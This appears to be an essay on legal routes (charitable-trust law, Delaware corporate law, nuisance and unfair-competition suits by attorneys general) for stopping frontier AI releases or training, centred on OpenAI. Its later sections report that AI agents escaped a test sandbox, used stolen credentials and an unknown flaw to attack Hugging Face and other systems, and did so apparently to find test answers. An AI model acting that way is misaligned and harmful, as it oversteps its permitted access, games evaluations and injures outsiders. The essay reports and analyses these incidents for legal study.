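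| Knowingly breaking the law | Any stockholder, on the same conditions | A violation of law that directors or officers knowingly caused | Few laws forbid a dangerous release, and early proof of knowledge is scarce | Decided cases on motions to dismiss; inference for injunctions against AI developers |
| Acts beyond corporate power (section 124) | Any stockholder, arguably without a demand; also Delaware's attorney general | The company lacks the power to do the act | An illegal act may not be one the company lacks power to do | Statute for the remedy; a disputed academic theory for its use against illegal acts |
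| Failure to strike the PBC balance (section 365) | Holders of 2% of the shares, or of $2 million worth if the company is listed and that is less | A decision that was uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person would approve | The test favours directors, and 2% of a large private developer costs billions | Statute; inference on how judges would apply it to AI |

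## Enforcing a charitable purpose: attorneys general, members and donors

A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI and appoints the directors of the PBC that trains and sells the models. After the restructuring of October 2025 it also held about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). A charity has no stockholders to sue on its behalf, but state attorneys general can go to court to hold its directors to its charitable purpose. The claims in this section don't work against the other large American developers, such as Google, Meta and Anthropic, because no charity controls them.

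### Why nobody has to wait for a loss

A charity's directors break the law when they use its property for something other than its purpose, even if no one loses money. Directors who turned an orphanage into a profitable hotel would still be in breach. A judge can therefore stop the conversion before it happens, without asking what it will cost. An oversight claim is much harder to bring early, because Delaware judges expect a corporate "trauma" before they hold directors liable.

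According to a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation, California law treats all the assets of a nonprofit organised and operated in the state for charitable purposes as a charitable trust, meaning that the nonprofit must use them for those purposes. The people who benefit are usually too numerous or too vaguely defined to sue, so the attorney general sues for them. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, has the same role there. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

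A California case shows how early such a suit can come. In the early 1960s, most trustees of a college of osteopathy decided to turn it into an ordinary medical school, and a minority sued over the change of purpose, not a loss of money. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court let the suit proceed, reasoning that an attorney general might be slower than a trustee to learn of wrongdoing or see why it mattered.

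The claim covers directors who abandon the charitable purpose, but not those who pursue it unwisely. Michael Dorff, a law scholar at UCLA, told the journalist Garrison Lovely that a nonprofit can change its purpose only when the original one is defunct. The March of Dimes could do so because its cause, polio, had nearly disappeared. Dorff was discussing OpenAI's plan to give up nonprofit control, which is a clear change of purpose. Whether a reckless release also counts as one is less clear. An attorney general would point out that Jennings's office described OpenAI's mission as including the safe development and distribution of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI would answer that selling models spreads the benefits and pays for the research.

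The outcome would probably depend on the directors' reasons. Directors who release a dangerous model to raise the share price are using a charity's property to benefit stockholders, but those who honestly think the release will leave humanity better off are still pursuing the mission, even if they are badly wrong.

### Who may sue in California

Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code lists who can sue to "enjoin, correct, obtain damages for or to otherwise remedy" a breach of charitable trust.

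| Plaintiff | Condition under section 5142 | Position at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | None | Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, can sue |
| Relator, a private person suing in the state's name | The attorney general's permission | Nobody appears to have it |
| Officer or director of the charity | None, and one is enough | Any director of the Foundation, if California law applies |
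| Member, in the charity's name | Must first press the board to act, or explain why not | The Foundation appears to have no outside members |
| Donor or other private person | A reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets | Musk's claim as a donor failed as too late |

Anyone who sues must notify the attorney general, who may join the case. The section also protects outsiders who deal with a charity. A judge can't block a contract unless all its parties are in the case, or if one of them has paid in good faith without knowing about the charitable restriction. Microsoft would have trouble claiming that it didn't know about OpenAI's mission, but an ordinary customer might not.

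The director's right to sue could be important. Two of the Foundation's eleven directors don't sit on the PBC's board. They are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs its safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on 9 September 2026, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026). Either might hear of a dangerous plan weeks before an attorney general did. The other directors couldn't end the case by voting the plaintiff off the board, because the California Supreme Court held in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) that a director who loses her seat after suing can continue the case.

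A relator usually pays for the case while the attorney general keeps control of it. Musk's experience suggests that an attorney general may turn away someone who appears to want the charity's assets. He asked Bonta to join his suit, but Bonta refused in April 2025, writing that Musk hadn't shown a benefit to the public and seemed to want the assets for himself (*California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). A group led by Musk had bid $97 billion for control of OpenAI that February. A safety organisation with no AI business would be a more plausible relator.

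### Whether California law reaches a Delaware charity

Section 5142 is worded for charities incorporated in California, and the Foundation isn't one. Under the internal affairs doctrine, Delaware law would normally govern its directors' duties. In its response to a petition to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) noted that the petitioners had made arguments about this doctrine, the scope of his office's authority and the choice between California and Delaware law. No court seems to have settled those questions for OpenAI.

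The differences between California and Delaware law matter most to a dissenting director. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director bring a derivative suit. A director of the Foundation who could sue under section 5142 of the California Corporations Code might therefore have no claim under Delaware law.

Bonta faces fewer obstacles. California's charity statute, the Supervision Act, makes him responsible for out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. The Foundation accepted in its October 2025 agreement with him that it operates and holds charitable assets there. He also has ten years to sue over misuse of a charity's assets, so he would avoid Musk's problem with delay.

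The leading Delaware case is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which the attorney general challenged a family foundation's stock deal with the relatives who controlled it. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of a charitable corporation owe the duties of corporate directors, not the stricter ones of trustees. But because a charity has a limited purpose, its directors also have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect its assets. An act that clearly threatens the purpose or the assets is beyond the corporation's powers. A charity's charter is narrower than a software company's, so Jennings could sue under section 124 with a much better argument than any stockholder has.

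*Oberly* also helps the directors. The court refused to second-guess the wisdom of a charity's valid decisions, just as it would for a business, and it let the stock deal stand.

### The Hershey sale of 2002

The best-known case of an attorney general stopping a charity before any harm occurred concerned the Hershey trust's plan to sell Hershey Foods in 2002. Milton Hershey and his wife set up the trust in Pennsylvania in 1909 to run a school for orphans, and he later gave it most of his fortune in company stock. By 2002 the trust held about 31% of Hershey Foods' shares and 77% of the votes, and more than half of its money was in the company. Prudent trustees usually diversify more than this, and the attorney general's own staff had reportedly urged them to do so. In July 2002 news broke that the trustees were looking for a buyer for the company, and the share price jumped from $62.50 to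 $78.30.

Many people in the town of Hershey worked for the company, and they protested. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, was running for governor. In August he asked the Orphans' Court, the division of the county court that supervises charities, to require its approval for any sale. He then asked for a preliminary injunction. He didn't need to show that the trust deed forbade a sale, and the school stood to gain from a high price. He alleged harm mostly to the town. He argued that a buyer would probably cut jobs and close plants, and that no later ruling could restore the trust's control once it was gone.

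Judge Warren Morgan held a hearing on 3 September and granted the injunction the next day, before any buyer had signed anything. It barred the trustees from making any agreement that would or could commit them to selling the shares, until he ordered otherwise. Morgan accepted that an attorney general may ask whether a trustee's use of a power harms the public, even when the trust deed grants that power.

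The trustees appealed and kept collecting bids, including one of about $12.5 billion from Wrigley, the chewing-gum company. On 17 September their board voted 10 to 7 to call off the sale. At about the same time a state appeals court upheld the injunction, asking only whether the judge had reasonable grounds for it. No court held a trial on whether the sale would have been wrong. The dispute lasted less than two months.

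The share price fell back to $65. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) estimated that stopping the sale cost the trust roughly $850 million. If that estimate is right, Fisher protected the town's jobs at the expense of the needy children for whom the trust existed. He lost the election, but that November Pennsylvania's legislature passed a law requiring trustees to notify the attorney general before giving up control of such a company.

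### What carries over to a training run

*Hershey* is a useful precedent for an attorney general who wants to stop an AI developer. The judge based the injunction on predicted harm, granted it a day after the hearing, and didn't require the attorney general to prove that the trustees had acted in bad faith. Fisher's position was also weaker in one respect than Bonta's or Jennings's would be, because the townspeople he was protecting were not the trust's main beneficiaries. If OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, they include everyone a dangerous model would put at risk.

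A sale of control is a single legal act by the trustees, which changes nothing until they sign and which a court can hardly undo afterward. A training run, by contrast, is weeks of engineering by a company the charity controls. A judge who stops it interrupts a business already under way, and OpenAI would argue that continued training is the status quo. The closest parallel to such a sale in AI is the publication of a model's weights, which nobody can reverse. A release through OpenAI's own servers is somewhere in between.

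The forecast of harm from the Hershey sale was also easier to believe, because people have heard of factories closing after takeovers, whereas no AI model has yet caused a mass-casualty disaster. The sale would also have changed the trust itself, leaving it with diversified investments and no say over the town's main employer. OpenAI has trained models since its early years, so a plaintiff would struggle to call one more run a departure from its purpose without showing why that run is different. At OpenAI, the equivalent of the Hershey sale would be the Foundation giving up control of the PBC.

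A Pennsylvania ruling doesn't bind judges in California or Delaware, and this one came from a court that supervises charities unusually closely. It is a good precedent on timing and the attorney general's authority, but a poor one on how to judge danger.

### What OpenAI agreed to in October 2025

OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office investigated too. OpenAI then changed its plan to leave the nonprofit in charge, and both attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions he had secured would ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose. Not For Private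 Gain, a campaign group that had opposed the original plan, counted twenty concessions. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to the charitable mission but much better than the first proposal.

Bonta's conditions are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which he and OpenAI signed on 27 October. These are the ones on safety:

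- On safety and security questions, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests or anything else (paragraph 8).
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the PBC's. A contract between the two bodies must give it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security (paragraph 9).
- Kolter, as chair, may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and receives whatever its directors receive (paragraph 10).
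- The committee can require precautions, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release (paragraph 11).

The Delaware Department of Justice listed nearly the same terms the next day.

The committee has used its power. Kolter testified during the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally asked for two releases to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the testimony and adds that, according to Kolter, nobody at the company pushed back. This partly answers the critic Robert Weissman, who had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. The two delays are still weak evidence of control, because the public doesn't know which models they concerned, how long they lasted or what the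 company would have done if it had disagreed.

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and the group found no sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the PBC. The memorandum entitles the Foundation to free staff and resources from the PBC, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. If the committee has no staff, the board has probably not insisted on any, and nine of its eleven members are also directors of the PBC.

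The terms cover releases better than training runs. The committee oversees both "model development and deployment", but the power to halt refers to releases. An attorney general could argue that starting a dangerous run is a safety action that needs the committee's approval. OpenAI has never published the contract that defines this right or explained how it understands "safety and security".

The gap matters because the worst known incident happened during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain, citing OpenAI's own reports, says staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June and advised that the tests didn't need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. It isn't public whether anyone asked the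 committee first. If OpenAI treated the restart as routine engineering, the approval right would not have applied.

### Notice and remedies

The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change in the PBC's mission, a cut in its own special voting rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. Those 21 days are about as much time as Fisher needed in Pennsylvania. Bonta can hire experts to review these transactions at the Foundation's expense. Jennings gets advance notice of significant governance changes. Bonta gets no notice of a training run or a release, but he has a right to meet senior PBC staff every quarter, or more often if needed, and to receive timely information about the company's operations. He could use those meetings to ask what OpenAI plans to release next.

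The California Department of Justice's memorandum with OpenAI has no remedies clause, sets no penalty for a breach, and doesn't include OpenAI's advance consent to an injunction. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. To enforce it, Attorney General Bonta would have to ask for specific performance, an order that makes a party do what it promised. Judges grant this when money would be no substitute, as is the case here because the state has lost none. Only Bonta and the Foundation are parties to the agreement, so neither the civic groups that pressed for it nor the public can enforce it.

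Bonta reserved all his other rights, so he can still sue under charity law. His promise not to object also depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him. If the company withheld something important, he could try to reopen the deal, but unwinding a finished restructuring would take years and wouldn't stop a release planned for the following month.

### Using the terms against a planned release

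Suppose OpenAI is about to release a model, and its tests could not rule out that the model could give serious help with a biological weapon. Nobody has litigated these terms, so what follows is inference.

If OpenAI never took the model to the committee, Bonta has a strong case. He could ask for an order forbidding the release until the committee has seen the test results and decided. The judge would only have to read the contract and the committee's minutes, without forming a view about biology. OpenAI could comply within days by holding the meeting, much as a board can cure an oversight failure. But the committee's meeting would be a stronger check than a board's, because the committee sits on the charity's side and is not allowed to consider revenue.

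If the company did consult the committee, Bonta could look at the PBC directors' reasons. Directors of an ordinary PBC may weigh profits against safety, but paragraph 8 bars OpenAI's directors from considering profits at all on a safety question. A board paper that weighed the risk of the release against the revenue lost by waiting would be close to proof of a violation.

The directors' lawyers can turn most commercial reasons into reasons about the mission. They might say that delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, or that revenue pays for safety research. Some directors will sincerely believe these arguments. A plaintiff would need candid emails to show that they were a pretext.

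Paragraph 8 also has a drafting problem. It records that the PBC's certificate of incorporation contains the mission-only rule. OpenAI could argue that it kept its promise to Bonta by putting the rule there, and that directors who ignore the rule breach the certificate but not the agreement. Bonta would then have to claim that the Foundation's directors are neglecting their charitable duty by letting the PBC break the rule. Jennings could argue that an act contrary to the certificate is unauthorised business under section 124.

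Bonta's position would be weakest if the committee had seen everything, argued about it and approved the release. The agreement lets the committee halt a release but doesn't require it to. Bonta would have to persuade a judge that the approval itself abandoned the mission, which *Oberly* makes very difficult in Delaware. He might succeed if the members had ignored their own experts without giving a reason. Otherwise the judge would probably see an informed decision by the body that both attorneys general had chosen to trust.

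An attorney general could also invoke the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the PBC must publish and follow in carrying out its mission. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. An attorney general could cite this promise against a training run meant to beat such a rival. But the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, and a judge would have to decide which rival was close and whether it was careful enough. A court seems very unlikely to do that on a preliminary record.

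### What the attorneys general have done since

On 6 May 2026 a coalition of more than fifty labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta to revisit the deal. According to EyesOnOpenAI (2026), evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit showed that OpenAI's leaders had judged its governance by their own financial gain. A member of the coalition accused the company of withholding important facts when it sought Bonta's approval. The coalition wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether the Foundation's governance and its compliance with the agreement were good enough to prevent conflicts of interest. It didn't ask Bonta to block a release or a training run.

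Bonta doesn't appear to have replied in public. His office opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September, but it concerned the Hugging Face attack. He then served a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a cybersecurity inquiry and doesn't mention the agreement. An OpenAI spokesman told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing the information. Delaware's Department of Justice has also served a subpoena, Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

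Neither office appears to have invoked the October 2025 terms in court. When California sued on 16 November, it named the Foundation as a defendant alongside the PBC, but the caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not its charity law. That choice makes sense because a nuisance claim avoids the argument over whether California or Delaware law governs the Foundation, and doesn't require the state to prove a director's state of mind. A charity claim would also raise the awkward question of whether Bonta's own safeguards were strong enough.

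## Attorney general suits for public nuisance and unfair business practices

California's suit against OpenAI claims that the company itself endangered and misled the public, so a diligent board would be no defence. An attorney general who sues on this theory does not need to own shares or make a demand on the board. He represents the people who might be hurt, whose injuries may not count in a stockholder's suit. But he has to prove a danger to the public, while a stockholder mostly has to prove what happened in board meetings.

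### How OpenAI's agents got out

Since July 2026, plaintiffs have had an example of harm from a model still being tested. OpenAI was testing experimental agents, AI models equipped to carry out long tasks on their own, in a test environment (a sandbox) that should have had no route to the internet, but hundreds of the agents found one.

California alleges that around 1,200 agents took part in a shared message board and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face logged about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI concluded that the agents were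 looking for answers to their test questions, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). No human had told them to attack anyone. OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later.

OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases, but the California Department of Justice alleges that the company deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. If so, a model may be most dangerous before release. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable," saying OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed sandbox without proper oversight.

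He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. That is consistent with Not For Private Gain's account that staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June. The complaint describes agents uploading thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public library of code, in May and June, and making roughly 17,000 edits to a site called DseWiki. It also describes access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June, and an attack on OpenAI's own systems in which agents obtained administrator-level control.

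CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta describing the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have involved an agent that bypassed a control but harmed nobody. A judge deciding whether OpenAI is a danger to the public will want to know in how many of them an agent reached an outsider's computer, and the state complains that OpenAI has refused to give it the details.

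### What California claims and what it wants

One of the state's two claims is under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Much of the claim concerns OpenAI's assurances to the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes, both of which Bonta alleges were misleading. In particular, he alleges that the company never built the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, its published rules for handling dangerous models. California judges ask whether a statement was likely to deceive the public, so the state doesn't have to prove that any customer relied on it. Bonta also bases the claim on the agents' access to other people's systems without permission.

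The other claim is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public. In California, the interference must affect a community or a considerable number of people. Judges weigh how serious the harm is against the social value of the conduct that causes it, so a good deal depends on how they describe that conduct. Bonta asks them to consider the value of unsafe testing, which is close to nil, while OpenAI will want them to consider the value of AI research, which California itself values highly. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI drew $366 billion in venture capital to the state this year, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

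The state wants injunctions, an end to the alleged nuisance, the return of any profits from the misconduct and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the UCL. If the judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Penalties for misleading statements can add up much faster. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on a count of individual deceptive communications about a surgical implant. Still, the injunctions are the remedy that could change how OpenAI works.

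Bonta said at his press conference that the state wanted an order requiring OpenAI to obey the law and make sure it tests and develops its models safely, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. He does not seem to be asking for a halt to training. The order he described could stop a particular run if OpenAI couldn't show that it had contained the model, but the company could keep training in the meantime. A group of attorneys general went further in August. They called on OpenAI to stop the testing that led to the breach until it could demonstrate that the testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI could decline that request, which came in a letter. A court order with the same condition would put the burden of proof on the developer.

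OpenAI has responded only through its spokesman, Drew Pusateri. He told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading developers have found. He also said that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the attack.

California doesn't appear to have moved for a preliminary injunction, and there seems to have been no ruling, settlement or attempt to move the case to federal court since 16 November. For someone who wants to stop a training run, the apparent lack of a motion matters more than anything in the complaint, because an ordinary civil case can take years to reach trial. By the state's account, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October, more than six weeks before Bonta sued.

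### The head start a public plaintiff gets

If Bonta does ask for a preliminary injunction, he will rely on *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983). The county accused a waste company of accepting kinds of waste that its permit didn't allow, and won a preliminary injunction against it. The California Supreme Court upheld the order and set out a test for public bodies:

1. The public body must show that it will probably win, under a law that specifically provides for injunctions.
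2. The judge then presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the potential harm to the defendant.
3. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the injunction would do it grave or irreparable harm.
4. If it does, the judge compares the actual harms on each side, along with how certain the outcome at trial is.

A private plaintiff in California starts at the last step, with no presumption.

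The court reasoned that lawmakers who forbid something and authorise injunctions against it have already decided that it injures the public, so a judge need not decide this again. This reasoning fits a permit condition well. The UCL also provides for injunctions, even against a company that only "proposes to engage" in unfair competition. But it prohibits practices in very general terms, and no legislator has decided that letting AI agents run in a leaky sandbox is one of them. This suggests that the presumption should be strongest where Bonta can show that OpenAI broke a specific law, such as the state's ban on unauthorised access to computers, and weakest where he relies on the word "unfair". It may add little to a public nuisance claim, because the state must already show that the public is probably suffering, or about to suffer, a serious interference.

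*People v. Uber* (2020) is the best evidence that a state can meet the test against a large technology company. California's attorney general and three city attorneys sued Uber and Lyft for treating drivers as contractors. A San Francisco judge granted a preliminary injunction in August 2020, although the companies warned that they might have to shut down in the state. An appeals court upheld it that October. The judges gave little weight to the cost of obeying the law. Voters then passed a ballot measure that exempted the companies from the law. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a labour statute expressly authorised injunctions against this practice, and the drivers were already going without benefits.

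The third step probably matters most for AI. A developer can plausibly argue that it would lose its lead over rivals if it had to halt for several months, and a judge might accept this as grave harm. That argument would be much harder to make against an order to monitor agents around the clock or keep them off the internet, especially when OpenAI says it is already spending heavily on both. So the presumption helps most with the modest order Bonta wants and least with an order to stop training.

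### How likely and how near the danger must be

A nuisance claim over agents that have already escaped dozens of times would be fairly conventional. The state would argue that the interference has begun and will continue. A plaintiff who fears that the next model will help someone make a biological weapon, or will escape permanently, cannot show an existing interference and must rely on the doctrine of anticipatory nuisance.

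Judges have long been wary of blocking a nuisance before it happens. Older California decisions require a clear showing that the defendant's plans will necessarily create one. In *Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Association v. County of Orange* (1994), the owners of an office park sued over jet fuel tanks at a nearby airport, and a state appeals court held that fear of a future injury can't by itself support a private nuisance claim. The owners couldn't sue for public nuisance either, because a private plaintiff must have suffered a special injury, a requirement that doesn't apply to an attorney general.

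*Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981) is more encouraging. A company had buried toxic industrial waste near a village that sat above an abandoned coal mine. Regulators had approved the site and nobody was ill, but the village's experts said the ground could subside and let the chemicals out. The company's experts disagreed. The Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to close the site and dig up the waste. It held that a court can act before an injury occurs if there is a "dangerous probability" of one, and it thought the evidence showed a high probability.

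Justice Ryan agreed with the result but thought the test too strict. He thought the required probability should fall as the harm grows more severe, so that a judge could stop a very destructive activity even if disaster was less likely than not. Anyone worried about AI catastrophe would want to make this argument. It seems right to me, and people reason similarly when they buy insurance against unlikely but severe losses.

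 It is one judge's separate opinion in another state, though, and California courts are free to ignore it.

Even under Ryan's approach, the plaintiff needs evidence about a particular model. In *Wilsonville* the experts could describe the mine, the soil and the chemicals. The equivalent for AI would be tests showing that this model can give serious help with a weapon, and evidence that the safeguards fail and that someone is likely to seek that help. A chief executive's guess about the odds of human extinction is much less useful because it covers the whole industry over many years, so a judge can't tell from it how much danger one run adds.

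### Florida and the states suing over ChatGPT

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten claims, including negligence, public nuisance and breaches of the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. The claims concern people who use ChatGPT. Uthmeier alleges that it encourages self-harm and violence and collects children's data without meaningful parental oversight. The suit followed a review of chat logs between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025.

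On 28 September Uthmeier moved for a temporary injunction, Florida's name for a preliminary injunction. He asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party safeguards and approval (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). He also asked the judge to bar the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from misrepresenting how safe it is.

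Much of Uthmeier's evidence consists of public statements by OpenAI's own people. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* lists some of them. Christiano, the safety researcher on the Foundation's board, sees "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term and thinks OpenAI isn't on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Altman told the UN Security Council that the company "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. Uthmeier called his motion a rare request for an injunction that the defendants had publicly endorsed, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

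That is good rhetoric, and Christiano's statement is evidence of danger because it comes from a director with access to the company. But Altman wants rules for the whole industry, which is different from agreeing to an order against his company alone. Pusateri made this point in reply and added that OpenAI had already paused training its most capable models. The pause ended three days after Uthmeier filed. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

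The motion has two other weaknesses. First, a temporary injunction is supposed to protect the plaintiff's position on the claims in the lawsuit, and Florida's June complaint is about what ChatGPT does to its users. An order on children's accounts fits that complaint, but a ban on developing new models hardly does, unless Uthmeier amends the complaint to cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack. Second, the Florida statute makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", according to Tom's Hardware, but OpenAI is based in San Francisco. California has a better claim than Florida to regulate how OpenAI tests its models, even if many of the chips are elsewhere.

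OpenAI tried to move the Florida case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back. Companies often move lawsuits to federal court by showing that the two sides are citizens of different states, but a state isn't a citizen of any state. An attorney general who sues under state law can therefore usually stay in state court, unless the claims depend on federal law. Bonta should be able to do so too.

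In October a bipartisan group of eight more states sued OpenAI in courts across the country, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Here too, the states seek more than the alleged harm seems to justify. They want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Nobody knows how to ensure that, so the order would in effect ban OpenAI from developing such models.

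### A private version of the same claim

Four nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco on 12 November. Like Bonta, they are suing under the UCL, but they want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models altogether. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the groups list five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, and the development of superintelligence. By the following day, no judge had ruled and no defendant had responded.

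Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws heavily on warnings from AI executives. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That warning is the most telling evidence because companies draft such filings with lawyers and know they can be sued for what they leave out.

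Private plaintiffs have a harder time than an attorney general. Since 2004, they have been able to sue under the UCL only if they have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court let an association sue because it had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy, and the nonprofits will presumably argue that they have spent staff time responding to AI. Private plaintiffs also don't get the *IT Corp.* presumption, which belongs to public bodies, and they can't collect penalties. The nonprofits face a further difficulty because they are asking one judge to decide whether an entire industry may continue.

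| Suit | Harm alleged | Order sought on training or development | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California v. OpenAI | Agents escaping tests and attacking outsiders; misleading safety promises | Test and develop models safely | Filed 16 November; apparently no motion for a preliminary injunction |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman | Harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children | No new models without outside approval | Motion for a temporary injunction pending |
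| Eight states v. OpenAI | ChatGPT coaching users to harm themselves or others | No self-improving models unless aligned with human values | Filed in October |
| Nonprofits v. five developers | Loss of control, cyberattacks, bioweapons | Freeze the most advanced models | Filed 12 November |

### What the new AI laws allow

Attorneys general are using these older, general laws partly because the new laws written for frontier AI provide little basis for injunctions. California's SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a fine of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own safety framework, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk or fails to report a serious incident, but it does not expressly let him ask a judge to stop a release. It also defines reportable incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which would exclude the attack on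 Hugging Face, though other parts of the definition might cover some of the 80.

SB 53 doesn't provide for injunctions, but Bonta can probably seek one under the UCL, which prohibits "unlawful" practices. Judges have long let plaintiffs use the UCL to enforce other statutes, and a developer that broke its framework would be violating SB 53. The caption of the OpenAI complaint doesn't cite SB 53, but the allegation about the missing monitoring system would fit such a claim very well. No court has decided whether the UCL can be used to enforce SB 53.

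The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and let the attorney general seek injunctions and fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments replaced the prohibition with disclosure duties like California's and cut the fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. It is less clear what became of the injunction clause, but even without it, Section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law has long allowed the attorney general to seek an injunction against any business that repeatedly breaks the law.

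California's SB 1047 would have helped the attorney general most, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after the legislature passed it. The bill would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down before they began training it, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have sought an injunction before any harm occurred. Because the bill specifically prohibited such conduct and expressly authorized injunctions, the *IT Corp.* presumption would have applied almost automatically. Without it, Bonta has to base the same case on nuisance law and developers' broken promises.

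### The case against these suits

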